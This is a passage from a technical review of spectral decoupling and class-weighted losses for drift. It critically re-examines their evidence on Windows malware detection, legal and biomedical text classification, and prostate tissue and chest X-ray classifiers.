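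The lower figure is more likely. The text mentions a gain of 2.71 points from removing features, which is exactly the increase from 36.40% to 39.11%. If the higher figure were correct, accuracy would also have dropped from 50.3% to 36.8% when only the validation files changed, whereas without feature removal that change made a difference of less than a point. The appendix row may contain a number from another row.

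The same 50.3% accuracy appears in the main text for the combined loss, next to an FNR of 50.83%. On a test set of only malware, accuracy and FNR must sum to 100%, so the appendix figure of 49.17% is probably correct. Removing features would then have added 0.4 points to the combined loss's accuracy, not the 1.54 stated in the text. Smaller errors include an FNR given as 4.68% in one place and 4.86% in another (the second fits the accuracy), and a stated gain of 12.27 points where the table shows 12.37.

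### Short-term and long-term accuracy

Maillet and Marais conclude that plain cross-entropy is slightly better for files close in time to the training data, and that the combined loss is better in the long term. They also see the penalties as a way to implement a detection policy, with a higher P_FN where missed malware matters most and a higher P_FP where analysts get too many alerts. They suggest testing whether several models trained with different losses could together do well in both periods.

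The results do not really support a trade-off between performance in the near and the distant future, because the two test sets differ in composition as well as date. MalwareBazaar contains only malware, so accuracy there is just the detection rate, and a program that flagged every file would score 100%. F1 adds no information, because without harmless files it depends only on the detection rate. More than half of BODMAS is harmless, so a detector that flags more files loses points there for false alarms.

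This difference disappears when only malware is counted. The combined loss also caught more malware in the short term, raising detection on BODMAS from 92.3% to 96.5%. Misses fell by 55% on BODMAS and by 19% on MalwareBazaar, the long-term test. Short-term accuracy fell only because the model misclassified more harmless files, which the long-term test did not include.

A rough correction is to combine the MalwareBazaar malware with the harmless files from BODMAS, keeping BODMAS's ratio of malware to harmless files. Plain cross-entropy would then have an accuracy of 68.6% and the combined loss 70.4%, so the advantage of the combined loss would shrink from 12.4 points to 1.8. If malware made up less than about a third of the files, the combined loss would be less accurate than plain cross-entropy, even on the later malware. These estimates assume that both detectors would flag new harmless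 files as often as the old ones in BODMAS, which nobody has checked.

Few organisations see anything close to one malicious file in three. Suppose that one file in a hundred is malicious and 10,000 files arrive, with malware like that on MalwareBazaar and harmless files like those in BODMAS:

| | Plain cross-entropy | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files caught, out of 100 | 36 | 49 |
| Harmless files flagged, out of 9,900 | 734 | 1,333 |

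With the combined loss, the detector catches 12 or 13 more malicious files but raises about 600 more false alarms, or roughly 48 for each additional malicious file caught. Some operators would accept that tradeoff, but the detector would probably be unusable as an alarm system with either loss.

It is also unclear how much of the drop in detection, from 92% on BODMAS to 36% on MalwareBazaar, is due to time. The two collections cover periods that meet or overlap in 2020, and they come from different sources. Part of the drop could reflect the kind of malware that people upload to a sharing site. The main tables pool the MalwareBazaar files from 2020 to 2023, so they do not show whether detection declined from year to year.

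### A weak baseline and settings chosen on the test files

Maillet and Marais acknowledge that they did not optimise their network and that it may not suit the task, and their baseline is indeed weak. Yang and colleagues trained boosted trees on EMBER and set the threshold for an FPR of 0.1% on validation files. The trees' monthly F1 scores on BODMAS were between 92% and 98%, which implies that they missed about 9% of the malware overall, with an FPR of around 0.03%. The residual network with plain cross-entropy missed 7.7%, but it flagged harmless files more than 200 times as often. The training sets differ somewhat, since the trees learned from 80% of the EMBER data and Yang and colleagues may have merged two editions. Even so, the gap is so large that an operator could gain far more by changing the model than by changing the loss.

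Boosted trees also came first in a comparison of 30 detectors. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained the detectors on EMBER files from 2017 and tested them on malware and harmless files from 2019 to 2022. They set the threshold at an FPR of 1% for the trees and five neural networks, but the other 24 detectors decide by majority vote, so their FPRs were not fixed. The trees' F1 score fell from 0.99 on a random test set to 0.78 on the later files. The best neural network on the later files scored 0.70, and another fell from 0.99 to 0.52.

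Those declines confirm that detectors trained on EMBER lose a lot of accuracy on later files. However, the scores of the best six models rose and fell between periods rather than declining steadily. Ponte and colleagues think forged dates or small samples in some periods may be partly responsible. This is another reason not to treat one pooled figure from MalwareBazaar as a measure of ageing.

A more serious problem is that Maillet and Marais picked the penalty ratio that did best on MalwareBazaar, a test set, and compared values of λ on the test sets too. A company training its detector in 2018 would have had to choose these settings using EMBER. A 5-to-1 penalty on misses would probably have been less accurate there than plain cross-entropy, because the classes are balanced and the validation files resemble the training files.

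They also measured feature importance on BODMAS, which they chose because it was the newest collection with both classes. The smaller models' results on BODMAS are therefore not an independent test. The objection is weaker for MalwareBazaar, because a company could have used labelled files from 2019 and 2020 to select features for a detector it deployed later. But the company could also have trained on those files, so the fair baseline would be a retrained detector.

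BODMAS also has fewer independent examples than its total of over 130,000 files. When Basciano, Farina and Monteleone grouped its malware by identical executable code in *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026), only 11,562 of the 57,293 malware files remained. A detector that learns to recognise one heavily copied program can gain hundreds of detections at once, so differences of a point or so on BODMAS deserve little weight.

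### What plain cross-entropy would do with a lower threshold

With enough data and a flexible model, a 5-to-1 penalty is equivalent to lowering the threshold to 1/6. Maillet and Marais compared the two losses only at a threshold of 0.5. They could have lowered the plain detector's threshold until it also flagged 13.5% of the harmless files in BODMAS, and then counted how much of the MalwareBazaar malware it detected. This would have required no new training or files.

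Flagging more files at random would produce part of the combined loss's gain in detection. Plain cross-entropy has an FPR of 7.4%. Flagging a random 6.5% of all the files it leaves unflagged would raise the FPR to 13.5%. On MalwareBazaar, it would also raise detection from 36.4% to about 40.6%, a third of the gain from the combined loss.

Lowering the threshold should do better, because it flags the most suspicious of the remaining files first. The size of the improvement depends on the distribution of the logits, which Maillet and Marais do not report. For a rough estimate, we can assume that the logits of harmless files and of later malware each follow a bell curve with the same spread.

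An FPR of 7.4% then means that the threshold is 1.45 standard deviations above the average harmless logit. To reach an FPR of 13.5%, the operator has to lower the threshold by about 0.34 standard deviations, to 1.10 above that average. Plain cross-entropy detects 36.4% of the MalwareBazaar files, so their average logit must be 0.35 standard deviations below the original threshold. The lowered threshold is almost exactly at their average, so the detector catches about half of them.

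The same calculation for the three pairs of models with consistent figures gives:

| Validation files and features | FPR of combined loss | Detection with combined loss | Estimate for plain cross-entropy at the same FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, all | 13.5% | 48.8% | 50% |
| Recent, all | 13.8% | 49.7% | 52% |
| Recent, fewer | 10.5% | 51.6% | 54% |

On these assumptions, a lower threshold would have worked at least as well as the combined loss in all three cases. But this estimate depends on the spread of the logits. If the malware logits varied twice as much as the harmless ones, plain cross-entropy would reach only 43% in the first case, and the combined loss would be clearly better. If they varied half as much, it would reach 63%. The combined loss may therefore have a real benefit, but the published figures don't demonstrate it.

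A proper test would include four detectors with the same network and features: one with plain cross-entropy, one with only the logit penalty, one with only the class penalties, and one with both. The researcher would train each several times from different random initializations and use older files to choose λ and the class penalties. Comparing all four at the same FPR would show whether the logit penalty improves the detector, and whether the class penalties do anything that adjusting the threshold can't.

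The comparison should also cover much lower FPRs. At an FPR of 13.5%, a detector that checks 1,000 harmless files a day raises 135 false alarms. *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) reports detection at FPRs of 1% and 0.1%, which are closer to what organisations need. A loss that helps at 13.5% may not help at these lower rates, because detection at 1% depends on the few harmless files with the highest logits.

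There are two useful ways to equalise the FPR. The first is to set each threshold on older validation files and keep it fixed, as an operator would have to. Basciano and colleagues did this with a new kind of detector that reads a text description of each file. They aimed for an FPR of 1%, but on later files it was 1.45%, with 93.5% of the malware detected. The FPR can miss its target by much more. In one of the tests by Yang and colleagues, a neural network that its developers had trained on a far bigger collection had a validation FPR of 0.1%, but flagged 6.7% of the harmless files in February 2020.

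Two detectors with the same FPR on old files can therefore have different FPRs on later ones. The second method is to match the FPRs on the later files, which shows how well each detector separates the classes but requires knowledge an operator would not have. If the combined loss did better under both methods, that would be strong evidence for it. If it did better only with fixed thresholds, the reason might just be that its FPR had risen more than the other detector's.

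Alharbi and Syed (2026) plan a related test in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*. They set the threshold so that a detector catches 95% of the validation malware, and do not adjust it afterwards. They also restrict the harmless files in BODMAS to the period of the malware, which would be an easy improvement to any repeat of the 2023 study.

### Newer collections with harmless files

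No independent replication of the combined loss appears to have been published, but suitable data now exist. Vieira and colleagues list two collections from 2022 that contain both malicious and harmless files and use the same 2,381 features as EMBER. TRITIUM has 19,712 malicious and 17,785 harmless files, and its malware comes from naturally occurring threats. ERMDS has 30,229 malicious and 76,662 harmless files, but its creators deliberately obfuscated files to make detection harder, so it is less suitable for measuring ordinary change over time. A researcher could run the original detectors on TRITIUM without extracting new features, though it would be wise to check the age of its harmless files first.

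Newer malware alone would not be enough to test this loss. Its main side effect is more false alarms, so a test also needs to check whether harmless software stays relatively stable over time. *LFreeDA* (2025) introduces MB-24+, a dated collection of recent Windows malware, but the harmless files come from clean installations of Windows and common applications and have no dates. The tests on MB-24+ assume that harmless software is relatively stable.

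The best candidate is EMBER2024 (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 3.2 million files that first appeared between September 2023 and December 2024. Each of its 64 weeks has equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, including 45,000 Windows programs. A file counts as harmless only if no antivirus product flagged it in a new scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. The standard split uses 52 weeks for training and 12 for testing. On this split, a baseline boosted-tree model detects 94.5% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%.

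Twelve weeks is too short to test a claim about long-term accuracy, and Joyce and colleagues found that the baseline was resistant to drift over that period. But the files are dated by week, so the data can be split differently. The first 16 weeks would provide 720,000 Windows files for training, more than the labelled training set in EMBER, and leave 48 weeks for testing. A researcher could then plot each loss's weekly detection rate at a fixed FPR to see whether the rates diverge over time.

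Testing the original 2018 detectors on these files would take more work, because EMBER2024 uses a new format with 2,568 features. Joyce and colleagues provide code for downloading the files from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products, but using it requires access to VirusTotal's programming interface. A researcher could then extract the old features from the files, although the software for this has become difficult to install. This would test the detectors on files from five to six years after training, with harmless files from the same weeks as the malware.

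## Laws and biomedical articles split by date

The class penalties produced most of the effect in the Windows malware test. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2022), in *Improved Multi-label Classification under Temporal Concept Drift*, tested spectral decoupling without them, on laws and biomedical articles from later years than the training documents. With large label sets, spectral decoupling raised macro-F1 by 7 to 23 points over ordinary cross-entropy. Most of the gain came from labels that were rare in the training data, and there is little evidence that much of it came from handling drift better.

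### Three collections of documents

The task is to assign topics to documents, each of which can have several. The network produces one logit per label, and each label is a separate yes-or-no decision with its own binary cross-entropy loss. Spectral decoupling penalises each logit.

| Collection | Training documents | Development years | Test years | Labels (small / medium set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
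| UK laws | 20,000 from 1975–2002 | 2002–2008 | 2008–2018 | 18 / 69 |
| EU laws | 55,000 from 1958–2010 | 2010–2012 | 2012–2016 | 20 / 100 |
| Biomedical articles | 80,000 from 1964–2015 | 2015–2018 | 2018–2020 | 16 / 112 |

The small label sets contain broad topics such as healthcare or finance, and the medium sets divide these topics more finely. Chalkidis and Søgaard fine-tuned small versions of BERT, with six layers instead of the usual twelve. For the laws, they used one pretrained on legal English. That model dates from 2020, so its pretraining text may include laws from the test years, though without the topic labels. If so, the test somewhat understates the drift.

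The evaluation uses three scores. Micro-F1 pools all the yes-or-no decisions, so common labels dominate it. Macro-F1 gives every label equal weight. Mean R-precision measures ranking, so it does not depend on a decision threshold. For a document with three correct labels, R-precision is the share of correct labels among the three with the highest logits.

### How much a random split hides

With ordinary cross-entropy, Chalkidis and Søgaard compared a random split of each collection with the chronological one:

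| Label set | Micro-F1, random | Micro-F1, chronological | Macro-F1, random | Macro-F1, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK laws, small | 89.3 | 80.4 | 87.5 | 75.3 |
| UK laws, medium | 78.2 | 69.2 | 45.6 | 36.6 |
| EU laws, small | 86.8 | 79.3 | 76.5 | 64.4 |
| EU laws, medium | 77.6 | 68.4 | 49.8 | 40.4 |
| Biomedical, small | 86.5 | 86.0 | 75.9 | 74.9 |
| Biomedical, medium | 71.9 | 68.6 | 48.2 | 47.1 |

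Random splits overstate performance by 7 to 12 points on both collections of laws, but by only about 0.5 to 3 points on the biomedical articles.

Chalkidis and Søgaard attribute the drift mainly to changes in how common each label is. By their measure, the label shares of training and test documents differ 5 to 29 times as much in the chronological splits as in the random ones. But the 29-fold difference is in the small biomedical set, where scores hardly fell, so this measure poorly predicts how much scores fall.

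Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024), in *ChronosLex*, object that the wording of the documents changes over time as well as the label shares. They split the training laws into an older and a newer half and compared the vocabulary under each label with that of the test laws. On the small EU label set, the average divergence was 0.38 for the older half and 0.29 for the newer one, where zero means identical vocabularies. A model trained on the newer half also reached a higher macro-F1 than one trained on the older half (64.1 compared with 59.2), although the halves were the same size. Correcting only for label shares would therefore not correct all of the drift.

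### Methods that treat each label as a group

Chalkidis and Søgaard chose most of their methods from research on group robustness, which tries to stop a model from doing badly on particular groups, such as blond men in the hair-colour task. They used the labels as groups, and none of the methods used the documents' dates.

- **Balanced sampling** draws training documents so that rare labels appear about as often as common ones. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy.
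- **Group Uniform** computes the average loss for each label's documents, then averages over the labels.
- **Group distributionally robust optimisation** (group DRO) gives more weight to labels with a high loss.
- **Risk extrapolation** penalises differences in loss between labels.
- **Invariant risk minimisation** (IRM) adds a penalty when rescaling the logits would lower the loss on one label's documents.
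- **Deep CORAL** pushes the network's internal features towards the same averages and covariances for every label.

On the medium label sets, these methods and spectral decoupling had the following macro-F1 scores:

| Method | UK laws | EU laws | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (ERM) | 36.6 | 40.7 | 47.1 |
| Balanced sampling | 38.8 | 54.7 | 49.2 |
| Group Uniform | 56.1 | 50.4 | 52.5 |
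| Group DRO | 28.5 | 27.8 | 16.9 |
| Risk extrapolation | 53.7 | 49.2 | 49.9 |
| IRM | 59.6 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Deep CORAL | 40.3 | 45.2 | 56.1 |
| Spectral decoupling | 59.8 | 52.5 | 53.8 |

Spectral decoupling beat cross-entropy on all three collections, by 23.2, 11.8 and 6.7 points. IRM did about as well on UK laws and slightly better on the other two. Group DRO did worse than ordinary training on all three. Chalkidis and Søgaard say this is because it rarely updates the weights of rare labels, which shrink almost to zero, so the method ignores the labels it should protect.

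The gains were slight on the small label sets. Macro-F1 rose from 75.3 to 76.8 on UK laws, from 64.7 to 68.9 on EU laws and from 74.9 to 77.2 on biomedical articles, while micro-F1 changed by less than half a point. Ranking got worse on EU laws, where mean R-precision fell from 83.9 to 79.4. It also fell by 2.2 points on the development documents, so the drop was probably not a fluke of the test years.

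Chalkidis and Søgaard also divided each medium label set into the more common half and the rarer half:

| Macro-F1 | Common, cross-entropy | Common, spectral decoupling | Rare, cross-entropy | Rare, balanced sampling | Rare, spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK laws | 55.7 | 62.2 | 17.0 | 29.8 | 57.2 |
| EU laws | 61.9 | 64.0 | 19.4 | 45.4 | 41.1 |
| Biomedical | 60.6 | 64.2 | 33.6 | 40.2 | 43.4 |

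On EU laws, scores improved ten times as much for rare labels as for common ones. The network trained with cross-entropy scored zero on many of the rare labels.

### Balanced sampling is the fairer baseline

Chalkidis and Søgaard state that all their group-robust algorithms, among which they include spectral decoupling, rely on a balanced sampler. The comparison with plain cross-entropy therefore changes both the sampling and the loss. Isolating the effect of the penalty requires comparing spectral decoupling with plain cross-entropy that also uses balanced sampling.

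On EU laws, the penalty then lowered the score by 2.2 points instead of raising it by 11.8. Balanced sampling also scored higher on the development documents, averaging 60.4 over three runs compared with 58.8, and the scores varied by less than a point between runs. On biomedical articles, the penalty still raised the score by 4.6 points, and on the three small label sets it raised scores by between 1.6 and 4 points.

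The largest gain over balanced sampling, 21 points on UK laws, is uncertain. Balanced sampling's published scores for common and rare labels (58.4 and 29.8) average about 44, but its published score for all labels together is 38.8. If 44 is right, the gain is about 16 points. Deep CORAL's scores on UK laws have the same discrepancy, with an average of about 55 and a published overall score of 40.3. The scores for spectral decoupling and plain cross-entropy do not have this discrepancy.

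On UK laws, the plain baseline has a development macro-F1 of 27.7 with a standard deviation of 19.6, which is what two runs at about 41.5 and one at zero would give. Micro-F1 varied by only 0.3 points over the same runs, so the zero is probably a recording error. Even at 41.5, the baseline would be far below spectral decoupling's 69.3 on the same documents.

### Drift or rare labels?

If spectral decoupling counteracts drift, it should help most where drift does the most harm. The table compares how much macro-F1 fell under cross-entropy from the random split to the chronological split with how much spectral decoupling raised it on the chronological split.

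| Label set | Lost with chronological split | Gained with spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| UK laws, small | 12.2 | 1.5 |
| EU laws, small | 12.1 | 4.2 |
| Biomedical, small | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| UK laws, medium | 9.0 | 23.2 |
| EU laws, medium | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| Biomedical, medium | 1.1 | 6.7 |

The gain from spectral decoupling depends on the number of labels, not the size of the drift. The small and medium UK sets have the same documents and years, and drift lowers performance slightly more on the small set, yet the gain is 1.5 points on the small set and 23.2 on the medium one. On all three medium sets, spectral decoupling raised performance by more than drift had lowered it, so at least part of the gain must come from something other than countering drift.

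Running both losses on random splits of the same collections would directly test whether the penalty helps with drift or with rare labels. Chalkidis and Søgaard ran only cross-entropy on those splits. On EU laws, the penalty gained 12 points with the split by date. If it also gained 12 with a random split, the gain would come from better handling of rare labels, but if it gained only 3, the other 9 would come from better handling of drift.

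Their appendix does include a random split of another collection, about 50,000 discharge summaries from US hospitals. Anonymisation had scrambled the dates, which made a chronological split impossible. The columns for micro-F1 and macro-F1 appear to be swapped, judging by the scores on the same records in Kementchedjhieva and Chalkidis (2023), *An Exploration of Encoder-Decoder Approaches to Multi-Label Classification*. With the columns corrected, the macro-F1 scores are:

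| Method | 19 labels | 184 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 60.2 | 10.3 |
| Balanced sampling | 62.4 | 12.6 |
| Spectral decoupling | 67.2 | 16.1 |

Without drift between training and test data, spectral decoupling scored 6 to 7 points higher than cross-entropy and 3.5 to 5 points higher than balanced sampling. Its gains on the biomedical articles were about the same.

Better performance on rare labels could still be useful under drift. A topic that was rare before 2010 may become common after a war or a pandemic, and a model that has learned it will then perform better. Chalkidis and Søgaard give this uncertainty about future events as a reason to look beyond resampling. Macro-F1 is a poor test of the idea because it weights all topics equally, however common they become. A more informative test would be whether the labels whose frequency grew most between training and test also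 gained most from the penalty.

### Ignored labels and starved features

Chalkidis and Søgaard's own explanation is "label degeneration", in which the common labels dominate the loss, so the network specialises in them and stops predicting the rest. They argue that penalising overconfident predictions discourages this. They distinguish label degeneration from gradient starvation.

The network doesn't learn a starved feature because it already classifies the training examples correctly. When it ignores a label, however, it is wrong about nearly every document with that label. Each of those documents has a gradient close to its maximum of 1, but there are too few of them to have much effect on a network that all the labels share.

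A short calculation suggests how the logit penalty could help. Take a label that occurs in 1% of the documents. Before the network has learned any words that indicate this label, its best logit is the one that fits the 1% share. With cross-entropy, that is ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ −4.6. With the (λ/2)z² penalty and λ = 0.1, it solves

σ(z) − 0.01 + 0.1z = 0,

which gives z ≈ −1.6. The words in a document then have to raise the logit by 1.6 instead of 4.6 before the network assigns the label at a threshold of 0.5. The penalty changes no decision at that threshold in a fully flexible model trained to the end, but a network that stops training early may cross it sooner with the penalty than without.

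Early stopping may have contributed to the very low baseline on UK laws, but nobody has tested this. According to the settings published with their code, Chalkidis and Søgaard kept the version of each network with the best micro-F1 on the development documents, a score that common labels dominate. Twenty passes over the data in batches of 64 are only about 6,250 steps on UK laws, compared with 17,000 on EU laws.

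The ranking scores also suggest that the network trained with cross-entropy usually ranked the right rare labels near the top but gave them too low a probability. On UK laws, its mean R-precision was nearly the same for rare labels (76.2) as for common ones (77.2), but its micro-F1 was much lower (38.4 compared with 71.8). Spectral decoupling raised R-precision on rare labels by 6 points and micro-F1 by 26. A lower threshold for rare labels, chosen on the development documents, might have achieved much of the gain without changing the loss. However, R-precision compares labels within a document, so it doesn't show how many wrong labels a lower threshold would add to other documents.

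In one experiment, adding a logit penalty to a loss that already balances the classes made the results worse. On the medium EU label set, Group Uniform had a macro-F1 of 50.4. Adding the logit penalty lowered it to 46.3, below either method alone. Adding the IRM penalty as well raised the score to 54.2, about the same as IRM alone or balanced sampling. The paper does not give the value of λ for any of these runs, so the logit penalty may have been too strong.

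### Larger models with ordinary cross-entropy

Spectral decoupling helped less with a better architecture, the label-wise attention network, in which each label has its own attention head to pick out the words that matter for that label. On the medium EU set, switching to this network raised macro-F1 from 40.7 to 49.0 with cross-entropy but only from 52.5 to 54.5 with spectral decoupling. The penalty's advantage over cross-entropy shrank from 11.8 points to 5.5, and its lead over balanced sampling was just 0.7 points. It also ranked labels less well than cross-entropy, with a mean R-precision of 70.4 compared with 72.3. Chalkidis and Søgaard suspect that the penalty makes the network consider all labels and so blurs the differences between them.

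Chalkidis later worked with Kementchedjhieva on the same collections, using larger language models and no special loss. They trained a plain classifier on the encoder of T5, a Google language model. In *Retrieval-augmented Multi-label Text Classification* (Chalkidis and Kementchedjhieva, 2023), they used models with 110 million parameters, pretrained on legal or biomedical text, and used macro-F1 instead of micro-F1 to decide when to stop training.

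| Macro-F1 on the medium label sets | UK laws | EU laws | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small BERT, cross-entropy | 36.6 | 40.7 | 47.1 |
| Small BERT, spectral decoupling | 59.8 | 52.5 | 53.8 |
| T5 encoder, cross-entropy | 64.9 | 48.2 | 60.1 |
| 110-million-parameter model, cross-entropy | not tested | 52.3 | 65.7 |

The T5 scores for EU laws and biomedical articles cover 127 and 116 labels instead of 100 and 112. The extra labels are probably rare, which would lower the average. Even so, a larger model with ordinary cross-entropy matched or beat the small one with spectral decoupling on every collection, with a 12-point lead on biomedical articles. Spectral decoupling might also improve the larger models, but no later study of these collections appears to have tried it.

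### Later work that uses the dates

Researchers who returned to these collections have mostly tried to use time itself. Santosh and colleagues used time periods instead of labels as the groups for IRM, group DRO and Deep CORAL. On the small UK set, all three methods beat ordinary training by 0.5 to 3 points of macro-F1. On the medium UK set and both EU sets, all three scored 3 to 5 points below ordinary training. They attribute the lower scores to the methods suppressing whatever changes over time, when the model would do better to follow the change.

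Training on the old documents in chronological order worked better, as long as the model also kept training on earlier ones. This method, experience replay, raised macro-F1 from 75.0 to 80.3 on the small UK set, but only from 67.7 to 68.3 on the small EU set and from 44.2 to 45.4 on the medium EU set. It needs no documents from after the cut-off date, so it is a direct alternative to a new loss.

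*Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation* (Liu, Han and Huang, 2026) adapts a model using unlabelled later documents. The method finds new documents that seem unfamiliar to the model, retrieves similar old documents with known labels, replaces terms in the old ones with synonyms, and trains on the result. Before adaptation, a model trained only on the earliest EU laws had a macro-F1 on 21 broad topics of 67.0 for laws from that period and 46.8 for later ones. Adaptation raised the score on later laws to 56.2, while a model trained on labelled laws from the later period reached 71.7.

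## Tissue slides and chest X-rays from later years and other hospitals

When a hospital buys a new scanner or changes how it stains tissue, its images look different but the old labels stay correct. A new loss has the best chance of countering this kind of drift. Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2022) tested the logit penalty on such changes in *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*. The penalty raised accuracy by 9.5 percentage points on slides from a hospital in another country, but by only 1 point on slides from later patients at the same hospital.

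### Four test sets for a prostate cancer classifier

The classifier labels tiles, small square images taken from microscope slides, as cancerous or benign. The slides come from 30 patients who had their prostates removed at Helsinki University Hospital in 2014 or 2015. Pohjonen and colleagues set aside five patients for testing and four for validation, and trained on the large-format slides of the other 21, all digitised with the same scanner.

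The baseline was cross-entropy with weight decay. The alternative was cross-entropy with the plain logit penalty, (λ/2)z², and no weight decay. They chose λ = 0.01 on the validation patients. Both versions used augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, for example by flipping or sharpening them. They trained five networks with each method and tested them on four sets of slides:

| Test set | Years of surgery | Main differences from training | Accuracy, both methods | Gain from penalty |
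|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out Helsinki patients | 2014–2015 | Patients | 96–97% | 0.35 points |
| Later Helsinki patients | 2019–2020 | Patients, years, annotators | about 76% | 1.0 points |
| Held-out Helsinki patients, second scanner | 2014–2015 | Patients, scanner, slide format | 90–94% | 3.6 points |
| Radboud University Medical Center, Netherlands | 2006–2011 | Hospital, scanner, staining, annotators | 75–90% | 9.5 points |

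The plot labels in Pohjonen and colleagues' 2021 preprint confirm that the gain of 1.0 is for the later patients and the gain of 3.6 is for the second scanner. Pohjonen and colleagues chose the order of the rows and describe each set as further from the training data than the one before, but they did not measure that distance. Ranking the sets by date would give a different order. The Dutch patients had their operations before the Helsinki patients, so the largest gain has nothing to do with how a classifier performs as time passes.

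One strength of this experiment is that a developer in 2015 could have chosen λ using the data available then, and the penalty did slightly better even on patients from the training period. In the Windows malware test, by contrast, the settings depended on the later files.

The number of tiles makes the test sets look larger than they are. The Helsinki slides from 2014–2015 gave 4.7 million tiles, but the first and third rows of the table are based on the same five patients. Tiles from one patient resemble each other, and neighbouring tiles overlap by 20%. Training five networks shows how much the results vary with the random starting point, but not how much they would vary with other patients.

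### Later patients and unreliable labels

Accuracy was about 20 points lower on the later patients than on the held-out ones, but much of the difference probably comes from the labels rather than from drift. Two observers agreed on the labels for the 2014–2015 slides, whereas each later case was labelled by just one of six pathologists.

In *Augment like there's no tomorrow*, Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2022) estimated what percentage of the labels in each collection were wrong. They trained a strongly regularised network on each collection and measured how far the network fell short of fitting the labels. To check the method, they flipped 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels in the cleanest collection and got estimates of 5.5%, 10.2% and 20.2%. The estimate was 0.03% for the 2014–2015 slides and 17% for the 2019–2020 slides.

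If 17% of the labels are wrong, a classifier whose true accuracy is a gets a measured accuracy of about

0.83a + 0.17(1 − a) = 0.17 + 0.66a.

This assumes that the classifier is no more likely to err on mislabelled tiles than on others. A classifier that is right 96.5% of the time would then score 81%, so label errors would account for about 16 of the 20 points. The measured 76% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 89%. The penalty's true gain would also be larger than the measured one, at 1.0/0.66 ≈ 1.5 points. That is still small compared with the roughly 7 points of true accuracy that seem to have been lost, and some of that loss may be due to harder cases rather than the passage of time.

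### Blurred, sharpened and restained images

Pohjonen and colleagues altered the held-out Helsinki images in controlled steps to find out which changes the penalty protects against. They sharpened the images, blurred them by averaging neighbouring pixels, and weakened each of the two dyes that pathologists use. Haematoxylin colours cell nuclei, and eosin colours the material around them. They also trained a third group of networks with weight decay but without the random alterations.

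| Change to test images | Simulated in training? | Gain from penalty over weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest sharpening | Yes | 4.6 points |
| Blur over 19 × 19 pixels | No | 12.4 points |
| Eosin reduced by 10% | No | 1.2 points |
| Eosin removed | No | 8.5 points |
| Haematoxylin reduced | No | About none |

The augmentation included sharpening, and it protected against that change far more than the penalty did. On the most heavily sharpened images, augmentation raised accuracy by almost 40 points, and the penalty added another 4.6. The penalty made a larger difference for blur and for missing eosin, which the augmentation did not include.

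This matters for malware because a developer can easily simulate a blurrier scanner but not next year's malware, so a defence that works without advance knowledge of the change would be useful. The haematoxylin result shows a limit of such a defence. Cancer changes the shape and arrangement of nuclei, so when the haematoxylin that reveals them fades, there may be little else for a network to use. No penalty can supply that missing evidence, and the same is true for a malware technique that did not exist during training.

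### Correcting the stain instead

The gain at the Dutch hospital seems to come largely from differences in staining. When Pohjonen and colleagues weakened the eosin in the Dutch images, the networks trained with weight decay became more accurate, which suggests that the original colours had caused errors.

They then tried stain normalisation, which separates the two dyes in each image and rescales them to match the training slides. This raised the accuracy of networks trained with weight decay by 7.5 points, compared with 9.5 points for the penalty without normalisation. Normalisation also helped the networks trained with the penalty, so a hospital could use both.

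Pohjonen and colleagues estimate that computing the penalty for a million images takes 0.05 seconds, whereas normalising them takes 38.5 hours. At that rate, normalising the tiles from one patient in the 2014–2015 group, about 157,000 on average, would take six hours. But a hospital can add normalisation to a classifier it already uses without retraining it.

### A planted shortcut

The results were much worse when the training data contained a strong misleading cue. Pohjonen and colleagues altered 25% of the benign training images and 2.5% of the cancerous ones by cutting 16 small squares out of each. In a balanced training set, 10 out of 11 images with missing squares were therefore benign. In the test set, every cancerous image had missing squares and no benign image did.

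The plain penalty gave no improvement. Pohjonen and colleagues then switched to the variant with four settings from the hair-colour experiment. After an extensive search, they found values that worked, but small changes to them lowered accuracy considerably. Because the search used the test images, they present the result only as a demonstration that the penalty can influence which features a network learns.

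| Training | Accuracy | Cancerous images caught | Benign images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 75.2% | 52.3% | 1.9% |
| Four-setting penalty | 83.7% | 71.5% | 4.1% |
| Weight decay, squares missing from all training images | 87.5% | 83.2% | 8.2% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two because the accuracy weights both classes equally. It shows that the penalty doubled the false alarms while reducing the misses, much as a lower threshold would. The four settings also favour "cancerous". With one logit per image, the loss is lowest at a logit of about 6.0 for a cancerous image and about −1.0 for a benign one. In this test the shortcut makes cancerous images look benign, so favouring "cancerous" is bound to help.

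By a rough calculation, lowering the baseline's threshold could have produced about two thirds of the gain. If the logits of both classes follow bell curves with the same spread, lowering the threshold until the baseline flagged 4.1% of the benign images would raise the share of cancers it caught from 52% to about 65%. Maps of the image regions that most influenced each network didn't differ significantly between the two methods, so there is little sign that the penalty made the networks rely on different parts of the images.

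### Chest X-rays from a second source

Real data can contain a shortcut of this kind when the two classes come from different places. Pohjonen and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, first on BIMCV±, a Spanish collection with about 3,000 patients who had the disease and 2,700 who did not, from the same hospitals and period. They then added PadChest, which has 114,000 X-rays of patients without COVID-19, all from one hospital in Valencia. A network trained on the combined data can do well by recognising the hospital, for instance from the letters that mark the left or right side of the body.

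The test set came from five other collections, with patients from at least 51 countries. The measure was AUROC, another name for AUC.

| Training data | Better method | Worse method |
|---|---|---|
| BIMCV± | 0.812 | 0.778 |
| BIMCV± and PadChest | 0.747 | 0.711 |
| Drop | 0.065 | 0.067 |

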